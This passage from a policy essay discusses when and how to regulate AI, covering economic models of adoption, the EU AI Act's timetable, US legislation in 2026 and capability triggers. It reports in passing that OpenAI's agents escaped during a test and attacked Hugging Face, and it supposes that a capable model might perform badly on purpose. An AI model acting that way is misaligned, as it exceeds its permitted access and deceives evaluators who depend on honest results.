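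Option value alone therefore isn't enough to decide between regulating and waiting. The two kinds of irreversibility aren't equal, though, because Congress can repeal a bad law, however slowly, but can't reverse an engineered pandemic. On the other hand, laws that outlive their purpose are common, while the worst AI harms are still hypothetical. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it keeps more options open than a permanent rule, provided they actually review it.

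### When time reveals the danger

Economists have built formal models of this trade-off, and their advice differs mainly because they make different assumptions about how people discover harm. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each of many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, after which some sectors won't be able to switch back. A disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable. Every year that passes without a disaster makes one seem less likely, however many sectors have switched.

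In simplified form, a sector should switch when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if it is, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. The loss includes the damage and the output the old technology would have produced.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least harm, and to speed up once society is fairly sure that it is safe. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman assumed a 20 percent chance that the technology was disastrous and an average wait of 20 years before the disaster struck. They also assumed damages of one to five times a sector's output, and that half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without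 a disaster would lower the chance that the technology was disastrous from 20 to about 8 percent. If the old technology grew by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it grew by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grew by 3.8 percent.

When a technology speeds up growth, that can be a reason to adopt it more slowly, but only when the possible damage is large. Faster growth makes a future disaster worse, and it also makes the distant future so rich that a few years' delay hardly matters. When the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

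Companies would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. A social media platform, for instance, could profit from AI-generated disinformation even if it did great harm to democracy. A uniform tax can't correct the order, so Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

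Acemoglu and Lensman's model suits a technology like today's AI better than AGI. It works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which they set at 4 percent a year. Many people who expect AGI expect much faster growth than that. Acemoglu and Lensman also advise caution about their conclusions, and accept that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

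### When only use reveals the danger

Gans questions the assumption that time alone reveals harm in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025). People learn nothing by waiting if nobody uses the technology. Laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm can look harmless in a short test and still change people's behaviour once millions use it.

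Gans's model has two periods, and wider use of AI in the first makes people more likely to discover any harm before the second. This favours adopting AI sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period but does damage of 3 in each period if it is harmful. A planner who couldn't learn from use would adopt it only if the chance of harm were below one third. A planner who can learn from use, and withdraw the AI if it proves harmful, can accept a higher risk. At a 40 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second, so the expected gain over both periods is 0.4. The planner should therefore try the AI despite expecting a net loss in the first period.

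This changes if nobody can withdraw the AI. An optimistic planner should then adopt it more cautiously than one who couldn't learn anything, because a full trial might cause irreversible harm. A pessimistic planner may still want a small trial, in case the results are good.

Both accounts of learning are right about some harms. Nobody could have worked out in a laboratory exactly how chatbots would affect schools. But testers can find out before release whether a model is good at hacking, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before their release. Gans focuses mostly on harms such as job losses and misinformation, which governments can usually do something about afterwards. His argument is a good reason to let people use ordinary AI products, but a poor reason to release a model that might help someone start a pandemic, because people would have to suffer the pandemic to learn from it.

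In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend combining the two kinds of learning. The regulator decides whether a developer may release an AI system at once or must first test it in a sandbox, a limited and supervised trial. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system to everyone or must withdraw it. The paper finds that taxes on harmful systems can't do as well, partly because the regulator can't observe how risky developers believe their systems are.

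### When the developer knows more than the regulator

Developers generally know more about their technology than regulators do, and they may gain more than the public if it succeeds or lose less if it fails. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) ask which rule would best protect the public under these conditions. They assume that development is irreversible and that the regulator knows neither what the developer will learn nor how much risk it will accept. They judge each rule by how well it does in the worst case.

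One proposal is an "adaptive sandbox", in which a company can develop a technology without any extra tax up to a limit that it can't pay to exceed. The regulator loosens or tightens the limit as it learns more.

Below the limit, the regulator can rely to some extent on the company's own caution. The company accepts more risk than the public would, so if the company wants to stop, the public would too. The hard limit is for the opposite problem, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each month without a disaster makes the company slightly more confident, until it is willing to continue when the public, given the same information, would still want to stop. In the worst case, the public ends up worse off than if the company had learned nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result against Altman's claim that the best way to make AI safe is to release it gradually and learn from experience.

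Koh and Sanguanmoo later add the passage of time in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), so that people learn both by expanding the technology and by waiting. The best rule is then a cap on how quickly a company may expand it, which keeps open the option of stopping later. They also show that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, this is the only rule of its kind that a regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway through.

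This is the most direct theoretical support for pacing, but it doesn't establish what the speed limit should be. The regulator sets the limit using its own information, so it could set the limit badly if it knows very little. Preparation and binding rules therefore depend on each other. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't think planning for the worst case is usually a good guide to policy, but they defend it here because the worst case is both plausible and very bad. In their models, the only effect of a race between developers is that companies accept more risk.

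### When safety research takes time

A slowdown also gives researchers time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies whether this would work under the AI Futures Project's proposed ceiling on risk. The regulator in the model promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below roughly 1 percent. To keep a rival country from taking the lead, it also promises that no advance in AI will come more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed.

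Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's guesses of 18 months from the Automated Coder to TED-AI at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If they had all of a company's compute, each halving would take about 2.9 months, and they would need at least 17.2 months in total. The regulator can allow 30 months (18 plus 12). Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

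In the most promising plan, a company uses all its compute for safety research for up to a year, then develops AI along the path it would otherwise have followed. Compute quadruples in a year, so after a full year the company can follow that path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. In one version of this plan, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work.

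Under that version, customers would lose 13 percent of the value they get from the company over five years. But they would get nothing for the first two years, and it is hard to imagine a company surviving that or a legislature requiring it. If safety research proved as productive as Gan assumes, 7.5 months of it at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only about 4 percent over five years.

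These percentages are much more precise than the guesses behind them. As Gan stresses, nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, and the model represents the rival only as a deadline. (Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the results.) A slowdown is only as useful as the safety research done during it, so a government that wants to keep pacing as an option could start by funding studies of how quickly that research reduces risk.

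### Laws that came too early and too late

Governments have regulated technologies both too early and too late. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) describes late laws as the classic pattern, in which a technology emerges and legislators try to keep up.

American drug law in the 1930s is a clear case of regulating too late. Manufacturers didn't have to test a new medicine for safety before they sold it. A bill to replace the old law was introduced in Congress in 1933 but made little progress. In 1937 a company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as a syrup, which killed about 100 people, many of them children. The following year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that new drugs were safe. People died because of the delay, but the law was a lasting success. People who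 prefer to regulate AI after harm appears can cite this case if they expect the first serious accident to be small enough to learn from.

Governments can also act too late to change which technology an industry depends on. Gans cites research on nuclear power, where military needs strongly influenced the choice of reactor designs. Other designs might have been safer or more efficient, but switching was hard once the industry had grown up around the first ones. Gans therefore wants governments to fund several approaches to AI, so that a safer one is available if the leading one turns out to be harmful.

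Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 shows the opposite mistake, regulating too early. It limited steam-powered road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk in front with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878, but the low speed limits, which were meant for heavy steam engines, still applied to the first motor cars until 1896. The Audio Home Recording Act, which Winter and Bullock criticise, had a similar problem.

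The prospect of a stricter law can discourage invention. According to a study that Gans cites, patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after it began to look as though courts might extend product liability. Patents are only a rough measure of useful invention, and some of the missing implants might have been unsafe. But patients who would have benefited from the others could not have known what they were missing.

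The historical record is hard to use as a guide to whether regulating too early or too late is the more common mistake. People probably notice late laws more often, because journalists can name the people harmed before a law passed but not the inventions that an early law prevented. On the other hand, the record contains only disasters that civilisation survived, so it may understate how much harm regulating too late can do.

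The examples are more useful as a guide to writing an early law. The Locomotive Act and the Audio Home Recording Act both regulated the details of particular machines. The 1938 drug law required companies to demonstrate safety, which still made sense when the drugs changed. *Adaptive Regulation* recommends that legislators plan from the start to review their rules as they learn more. It also warns that companies may find ways around a rule, so governments should prepare to cope with some harm as well as try to prevent it.

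### Which timeline deserves the effort

Governments have limited staff and legislative time, so they also have to decide which arrival date to work on first. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 implies a 28 percent chance that AI will match top experts during the current US presidential term, a 35 percent chance that it will do so during the next term, 13 percent during the one after that and 24 percent later. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that it would be a mistake to plan only for the next term, the likeliest of these. A government that did so would ignore the other 65 percent of the probability.

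It also matters how much a government could achieve on each timeline, which people in AI safety call leverage. The value of preparing for a timeline is roughly its probability multiplied by its leverage. If AGI is half as likely to arrive in 2028 as in 2035, but the same work would do twice as much good in the 2028 case, the two timelines deserve equal effort.

Many people who work on AI safety think their work would make the most difference if AGI comes soon. Few others are preparing for that, and the risk of an AI takeover is probably greater in that case. Preparation for an early arrival also has to happen now, since work aimed at a later one can often wait.

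Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives reasons for doubt. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and work out a strategy. Progress after full automation would probably also be slower, giving institutions longer to react.

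The note then separates preventing an AI takeover from improving the future without one. The value of prevention is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by how good that future would be. The value of improving that future is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover.

Forethought estimates that a future without a takeover would be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because an early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people would seize power. The 2035 future would also be 55 to 90 percent more valuable than if automation came in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments such as China's would have more influence by then. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

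Forethought concludes that work to prevent a takeover probably matters most if automation is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start immediately, so they should focus on the earlier part of that range. Funders should focus on the later part, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a year or two. Work to improve the future in other ways probably matters most if automation is more than ten years away.

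The percentages are the researchers' judgements, and they depend heavily on how bad one thinks Chinese influence would be. The advice is also for people deciding where their work or money would add most. A donor can ignore the 2045 case if others will deal with it, but a government is responsible for its citizens whenever AGI arrives.

Ord's idea of a portfolio suits governments better. He recommends that they put somewhat more effort into preparing for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least prepared. But they should also fund work that takes years to produce results, such as founding research fields or training students. He thinks specialists in AI risk may have neglected this work because they concentrate so much on the next few years.

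He supports this with a calculation about writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. If there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive first, the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. The same calculation applies to a course that trains AI inspectors. Someone who put the chance at 65 percent would expect the course to keep only 35 percent of its value, and might prefer to hire existing experts at whatever salary they asked for.

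A portfolio also affects how legislators should write laws. Ord thinks that by 2035 the leading companies and the main methods of building AI could be different, and China might have caught up in making chips, so he is less enthusiastic about plans that depend on present conditions. A law that identifies dangerous developers by how much computing they do and their revenue may work well in 2027 but miss the most dangerous developer of 2035, unless somebody has the power to update it.

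## Whether law can keep pace with AI

A law can protect people from a new danger only if it takes effect before the danger is real. Lead time runs from the decision to regulate until the rule takes effect, and warning time runs from the first accepted evidence of a danger until the danger is real. If lead time is longer than warning time, even a well-written rule comes too late. In the worked example about regulating too early or too late, q was the chance that the warning would come in time.

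Nobody knows how long the warning before AGI will be, but AI hacking gives a rough idea of how short it could be. OpenAI first gave a model a "High" cyber rating in February 2026. A government that treated that rating as its warning had five months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face and about seven before OpenAI rated a model "Critical". The "High" rating was precautionary, so many officials would have wanted firmer evidence, and waiting for it would have left them less time.

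Winter and Bullock point out that institutions are often slow to accept exponential growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year. Officials who underestimate AI's growth in the same way will have less warning of what is coming.

### The EU AI Act's timetable

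The EU's AI Act is a good example of how long a comprehensive law can take.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act | – |
| June 2024 | Parliament and the Council sign it | 3 years 2 months |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few practices start to apply | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2026 | Original start of duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 5 years 3 months |
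| December 2027 | Postponed start of those duties | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Postponed start for AI built into regulated products | 7 years 3 months |

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that an amending law moved the start date for stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, on an independent site about the Act, puts the delay at 16 months for these systems and 12 months for AI in regulated products.

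In the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council explain that they revised the AI Act because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and because national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise companies and check their systems. There may have been a political reason too. In The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser note that commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision.

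When the European Parliament and the Council signed the EU's AI Act in June 2024, less than half of the lead time for its duties on high-risk AI systems had passed. Writing standards and setting up authorities also takes years, so a government that passes a law faster may not be able to enforce it any sooner.

The Commission proposed the amending law on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. So the EU can legislate in about eight months when a deadline is close. Most of the law's changes gave companies more time, which is presumably easier to agree on than a new burden. But the law also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

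Eight months would still have been slightly too long for the hacking example.

### What the US federal government did in 2026

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the beginning of December 2026.

The White House can act much faster than Congress. In June it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5, with immediate effect. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and nobody can enforce it in court.

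The administration also tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the main attempts: an executive order in December 2025, a legislative framework in March 2026 and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law.

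The leading House bill on AI changed considerably without becoming law. By 4 June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had drafted a bill to stop states from enforcing laws on AI development for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

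OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. By late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and was pressing for a committee session in September to amend it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). In November, Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

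On 1 December the House voted 249 to 176 for a bill that speeds up approval of projects on federal land, including data centres, according to KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026). The Senate had passed it eleven days earlier. Congress made it easier to build AI infrastructure before it set any safety duties for the companies that would use it.

The new Democratic majorities may move faster starting in January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI caucus that plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. This could shorten the time between an incident and a bill, though Congress would still have to pass the bill.

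### What can grow during a two-year delay

During the debate over California's SB 1047, the newsletter Transformer imagined legislators who start work only after AI has shown a dangerous ability and then need another 24 months. If some quantity doubles at a steady rate, it grows over that time by

growth = 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

Over 24 months, a quantity that doubles every four months grows 64-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold.

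| Period | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (the EU's amending law) | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| 12 months (between annual reviews) | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 24 months (Transformer's example) | 64-fold | 11-fold |
| 36 months (the proposed limit on state laws) | 512-fold | 35-fold |

These doubling times come from METR's measurements of task length. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and a shorter one for recent years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

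A model that can do 64 hours of programming instead of one is not 64 times as likely to cause a disaster. Some crimes need only short tasks, such as writing a convincing fraudulent email. For others, such as making a pathogen, a model might be almost useless until it can help with the last difficult step, and then very dangerous. The harm also depends on who has access to the model, how well defenders have prepared and whether the model tries to evade its controls, none of which METR's measure covers.

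No one can assume the doubling will continue, either. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would have grown more than 50,000-fold between the EU's first proposal for the AI Act and the original start date of the act's high-risk duties. Legislators should conclude from this only that the models they see while drafting a bill may be much weaker than those it will eventually govern.

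### How rules go out of date

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation.

Suppose that better chips and methods halve the cost of training a model of a given ability every year. A model that cost $400 million to train in 2024 would cost $100 million in 2026 and $50 million in 2027. By then a new company could build an equally dangerous model without having any obligations to the state. The agency couldn't have fixed this by lowering the threshold for training operations, because the rules covered only models that met both that threshold and the one for cost.

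The fixed cost reassured start-ups and universities that no official could later extend the law to them. Legislators who make that promise have to accept that the law may later miss cheaper models.

The EU had a more fundamental problem, because the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted systems by their intended purpose. A system for marking exams would face stricter rules than one for recommending films. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could help with either task, so it did not fit neatly into this scheme. Legislators added a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those presumed to pose a "systemic risk" because their training used more than 10²⁵ operations. This was fairly easy only because the Act had not yet passed.

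Changing a definition after adoption is harder. Under the Act, an AI system in a machine or a toy may count as high-risk if it is a "safety component". The original definition was so unclear that it could have covered systems that posed little danger. Parliament and the Council had to pass the 2026 amendment to narrow the definition to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts.

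### Clauses that shorten the delay

Legislators can do some of the slow work in advance. Each of the five kinds of clause below removes a different part of the delay.

**If-then rules** let legislators agree on a response now and specify the condition that will bring it into force. The United States already has such a rule for unemployment benefits, which last longer in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level. For AI, Transformer gives an example from Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea. If a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, its developer could release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice from it. The developer would also have to protect the model from theft by terrorists.

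Leading companies have made voluntary promises of this kind, and SB 1047 would have required them to write and follow such plans. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* objects to relying on promises because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties and leave private firms to decide what is safe enough.

The EU nearly adopted an if-then rule for the high-risk duties. The European Commission proposed that the duties start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027, according to its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Legislators chose the fixed date instead. Companies can plan for a fixed date more easily than for an announcement, but they will face the duties in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

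The AI Act lets the Commission update some definitions without Parliament or the Council having to pass a new law. The Act lists specific high-risk uses in eight areas. The Commission can use a "delegated act", a kind of secondary legislation, to add a use that falls within one of these areas and is at least as risky as those already listed, or to remove one that no longer poses a high risk. It can change the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for general-purpose models in the same way. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, normally within three months.

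The Commission can't add a new area or change the list of banned practices by itself, so its power to update the Act is greatest for dangers similar to those legislators had already thought of.

A rule can expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. The June House draft would have ended its limit on state laws after three years. It would also have extended the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through fiscal year 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

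The effect of an expiry date depends on what expires. If Congress can't agree and a limit on state laws expires, the states regain their powers. If a safety duty expires in the same way, people lose the protection, so a company that dislikes the duty only has to prevent a vote to end it. Three years may also be too long. At the panel Keith covered, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

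*Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether to change the Act's high-risk uses and bans. The Commission must also evaluate much of the rest of the Act by August 2028 and every four years after that.

The Commission sent its first annual report in May 2026, about 21 months after the Act entered into force. It had consulted national governments in May and June 2025. Most participants at the meeting on the bans saw no need to change them, because the bans had only just started to apply and there was little experience to learn from. The governments' answers were out of date about a year later, because by July 2026 legislators thought that the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for the new ban on intimate images.

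One government had suggested considering a ban on AI systems designed to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought other EU laws covered the danger well enough, but flagged the idea for further monitoring. That judgment may have been right, and the ban might have missed OpenAI's agents in any case, because they were not designed as malware.

Annual reviews may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments follow several indicators continuously, the way quantitative traders follow markets, if powerful AI could arrive in the late 2020s.

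Legislators can give officials emergency powers to act first and leave review of the decision until afterwards. The EU's Digital Services Act has a clause like this for the largest online platforms and search engines. If extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or health, the Commission can order these companies to take measures for up to three months, provided a board of national regulators has recommended it. The AI Act lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

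An emergency power for AI would have to cover companies' internal use of models too, because recalling a model from the market would not have stopped agents that escaped during a test. The power would also need a short time limit to reduce the danger of abuse, which is the reason Winter and Bullock do not recommend wider emergency powers.

An if-then rule can save the two years that Congress might need to pass a bill, but none of these clauses provides trained inspectors, and if nobody has hired them, the rule will go unenforced.

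### Two triggers, tested

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of a concrete trigger: AI that can complete multiweek software projects on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. They write that either one would force people who assume a long timeline to revise that assumption. Late 2026 is a good time to test for both triggers, because AI may be close to both.

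For software projects, the closest measure is METR's time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Two working weeks, or about 80 hours, is a little over two doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, a model would reach 80 hours around the end of 2026, about nine months after METR's March 2026 evaluation. At seven months per doubling, a model would reach it in the summer of 2027.

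So AI may already have met this condition, or may be about to. METR can't confirm it, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its November study of Anthropic doesn't help much either, because the study's composite of tests doesn't measure the length of the projects a model can finish.

The wording also causes problems. A model with an 80-hour time horizon would still fail half of the 80-hour tasks. A company might treat a single success as proof of the ability, while a regulator might want success nine times out of ten. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real projects, where customers change their minds and nobody has written down exactly what counts as finished.

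For research, Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. The trigger is 50 percent, which the share would pass in early 2027 if it kept rising by the same number of points each month. But *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. By that measure, AI had already passed the trigger by then.

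The two figures are compatible, because people can decide what to build and have Claude write most of the code. But whether work counts as "substantially automated" depends on the measure, so a law would have to specify whether to count tasks, working hours, lines of code or something else. Anthropic also used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude led, people still supervised that work, and the figure covers only one company.

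So neither reading settles whether AI has met the conditions. Even perfect measurements would not settle the policy question, because one laboratory could automate 60 percent of its research and keep good control of its models while another lost control at 20 percent. Sarma and colleagues want these triggers only to prompt officials to reconsider their assumptions. The readings are good enough for that, but not for starting a waiting period or stopping a company from releasing a model.

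### Should the law act automatically?

Martin Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislators to go further and pass laws today that will respond to AI automatically. If AI caused heavy job losses, for example, one set of laws might raise unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich. If employment grew instead, another might improve sick leave. Other rules would become stricter as models became more capable. Legislators could ban developers from training models on research about human psychological weaknesses once models reached a certain benchmark score.

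He argues that legislators could act before a problem grows too large to control. They would have to think through several possible futures, and couldn't use uncertainty about which would happen as an excuse to do nothing. He also argues that companies would know in advance which duties they would face and when, so they could plan for them.

Transformer added that people who disagree about timelines can support the same if-then rule. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can expect the rule to stay inactive and cost almost nothing. This is a political advantage, because these people would otherwise oppose each other's bills. But Transformer argued that it was too early to write specific thresholds into law, because nobody knew well enough which abilities to look for or how to test for them. It favored requiring companies to write and follow their own plans.

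Sarma and colleagues are also wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and reached other milestones without any dramatic change in policy. The researchers attribute this partly to the difficulty of choosing thresholds in advance, disagreement about what a milestone means once reached, and the need to fit the response to circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

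This history can support either side. An advocate of automatic laws could reply that policy didn't change because no law required it to, which an automatic law would fix. A critic could reply that policy didn't change because an AI that passes the bar exam isn't very dangerous. If Congress had enacted a law in 2020 restricting any model able to pass the exam, the restrictions would have begun in 2023, and legislators would probably have tried to repeal them over the following year.

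The critic has the better argument about strict rules that depend on general ability, but the advocate does about inexpensive duties. If a rule requires only a safety test or a confidential report, applying it too early wastes some money, while applying it too late could leave a serious danger undetected, so a rough threshold is good enough. Stopping a release is much more expensive, so officials should first have to show that the particular model is dangerous.

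Legislators could also make the review of a rule automatic but leave its outcome open. When a model passed a threshold, for example, an agency might have 60 days to impose a stricter rule or publish its reasons for not doing so. The deadline would force officials to make a decision, though it could still be a bad one. This fits the advice of Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser, who say that legislators have more than one chance to regulate AI but that institutions tend to prefer stability to revision.

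Skladany's employment example is easier to automate than his rules for AI models, because official statisticians already measure unemployment and no AI company can change the national figure by choosing a different test. Legislators might still want to help workers whatever caused their job losses, which would remove the need to prove that AI was responsible.

### Gaming, disputed tests and delegated power

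A test becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence its result. Sarma and colleagues describe two cases from 2025. OpenAI had funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's results. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a popular leaderboard. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

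In both cases the company benefited from a high score, but under a legal trigger it would benefit from a low one. The company could test a model without the tools that make it most capable, or stop training just below a compute threshold and improve the model by other means. A capable model might also perform badly on purpose. The evaluators would therefore need to run the tests themselves, with full access to the model and enough time to find out what it can really do.

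AI companies hold the most useful evidence about automated research. Sarma and colleagues think companies should start measuring it in a standard way, but they see a collective action problem, because a company that publishes its figures when others don't may help its competitors and invite regulation. A legal duty to report would solve the collective action problem. It would also make the definitions more important, because a company could reduce its reported figure by having a person formally approve each step.

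Independent evaluators would also face pressure. If METR's measurement could trigger a law, companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars would have a reason to dispute the tasks in its tests. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect indicators: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, the automation of AI research, effects on productivity, investment in computing, and abilities that matter for national security. Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one, but they can conflict, and then someone has to decide which matters most.

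Whoever can change a law's compute threshold has considerable power. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An agency that could change this number could lower it to 10²⁴ and bring many more companies under the law without a vote in Congress, or raise it to exempt a president's allies. Frequent changes also make it harder for companies to know what the law will require by the time they finish a model.

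A legislature can let an agency change a legal threshold quickly and still limit that power. It could let the agency change the threshold by up to a factor of ten, require it to publish its evidence, and have the change lapse after a year unless legislators approve it. SB 1047's $100 million training-cost threshold would have suited such a clause. An agency could have lowered it to $50 million when training became cheaper, but would have needed the legislature's permission to lower it enough to cover a university spending $5 million.

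## How national strategies depend on when AGI arrives

A rule that slows American AI developers could help Chinese ones, and officials in both countries know it. This problem becomes more urgent if AGI is near, but a government can't decide how to respond from the forecast alone. Some people conclude that their country must build AGI first, while others conclude that rival countries should slow down together.

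### Why short timelines support both racing and restraint

The case for racing is that the first country to build AGI might keep its lead. Once AI does most AI research, a country a few months ahead could use its better models to improve faster than its rivals. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) describes an extreme version in which catching up becomes effectively impossible. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman has built AI systems for the US government. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) reports that President Trump said in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

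People who worry about unsafe AGI might also favor racing now. A country with a year's lead could later slow down and use part of that year for testing without falling behind its rival.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the best defence against AI-based attacks is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. He claims that such attacks come from Chinese models, but OpenAI's agents carried one out in July.

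The case for restraint starts from the same forecast. If AGI is only a few years away, researchers have little time to learn how to control it, and a race shortens that time. A country gains nothing by building AGI first if it then loses control of it. Racing may also fail to produce the lead that was supposed to give the country time for safety work, because its rival speeds up too. A government that believes it is about to fall behind permanently also has a reason to attack while it still can.

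RAND researchers found that the United States and China could be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose that a country racing alone gains b at its rival's expense, and that each country that races adds an expected loss of c to both. The first country's results are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −b − c |
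| Race | b − c | −2c |

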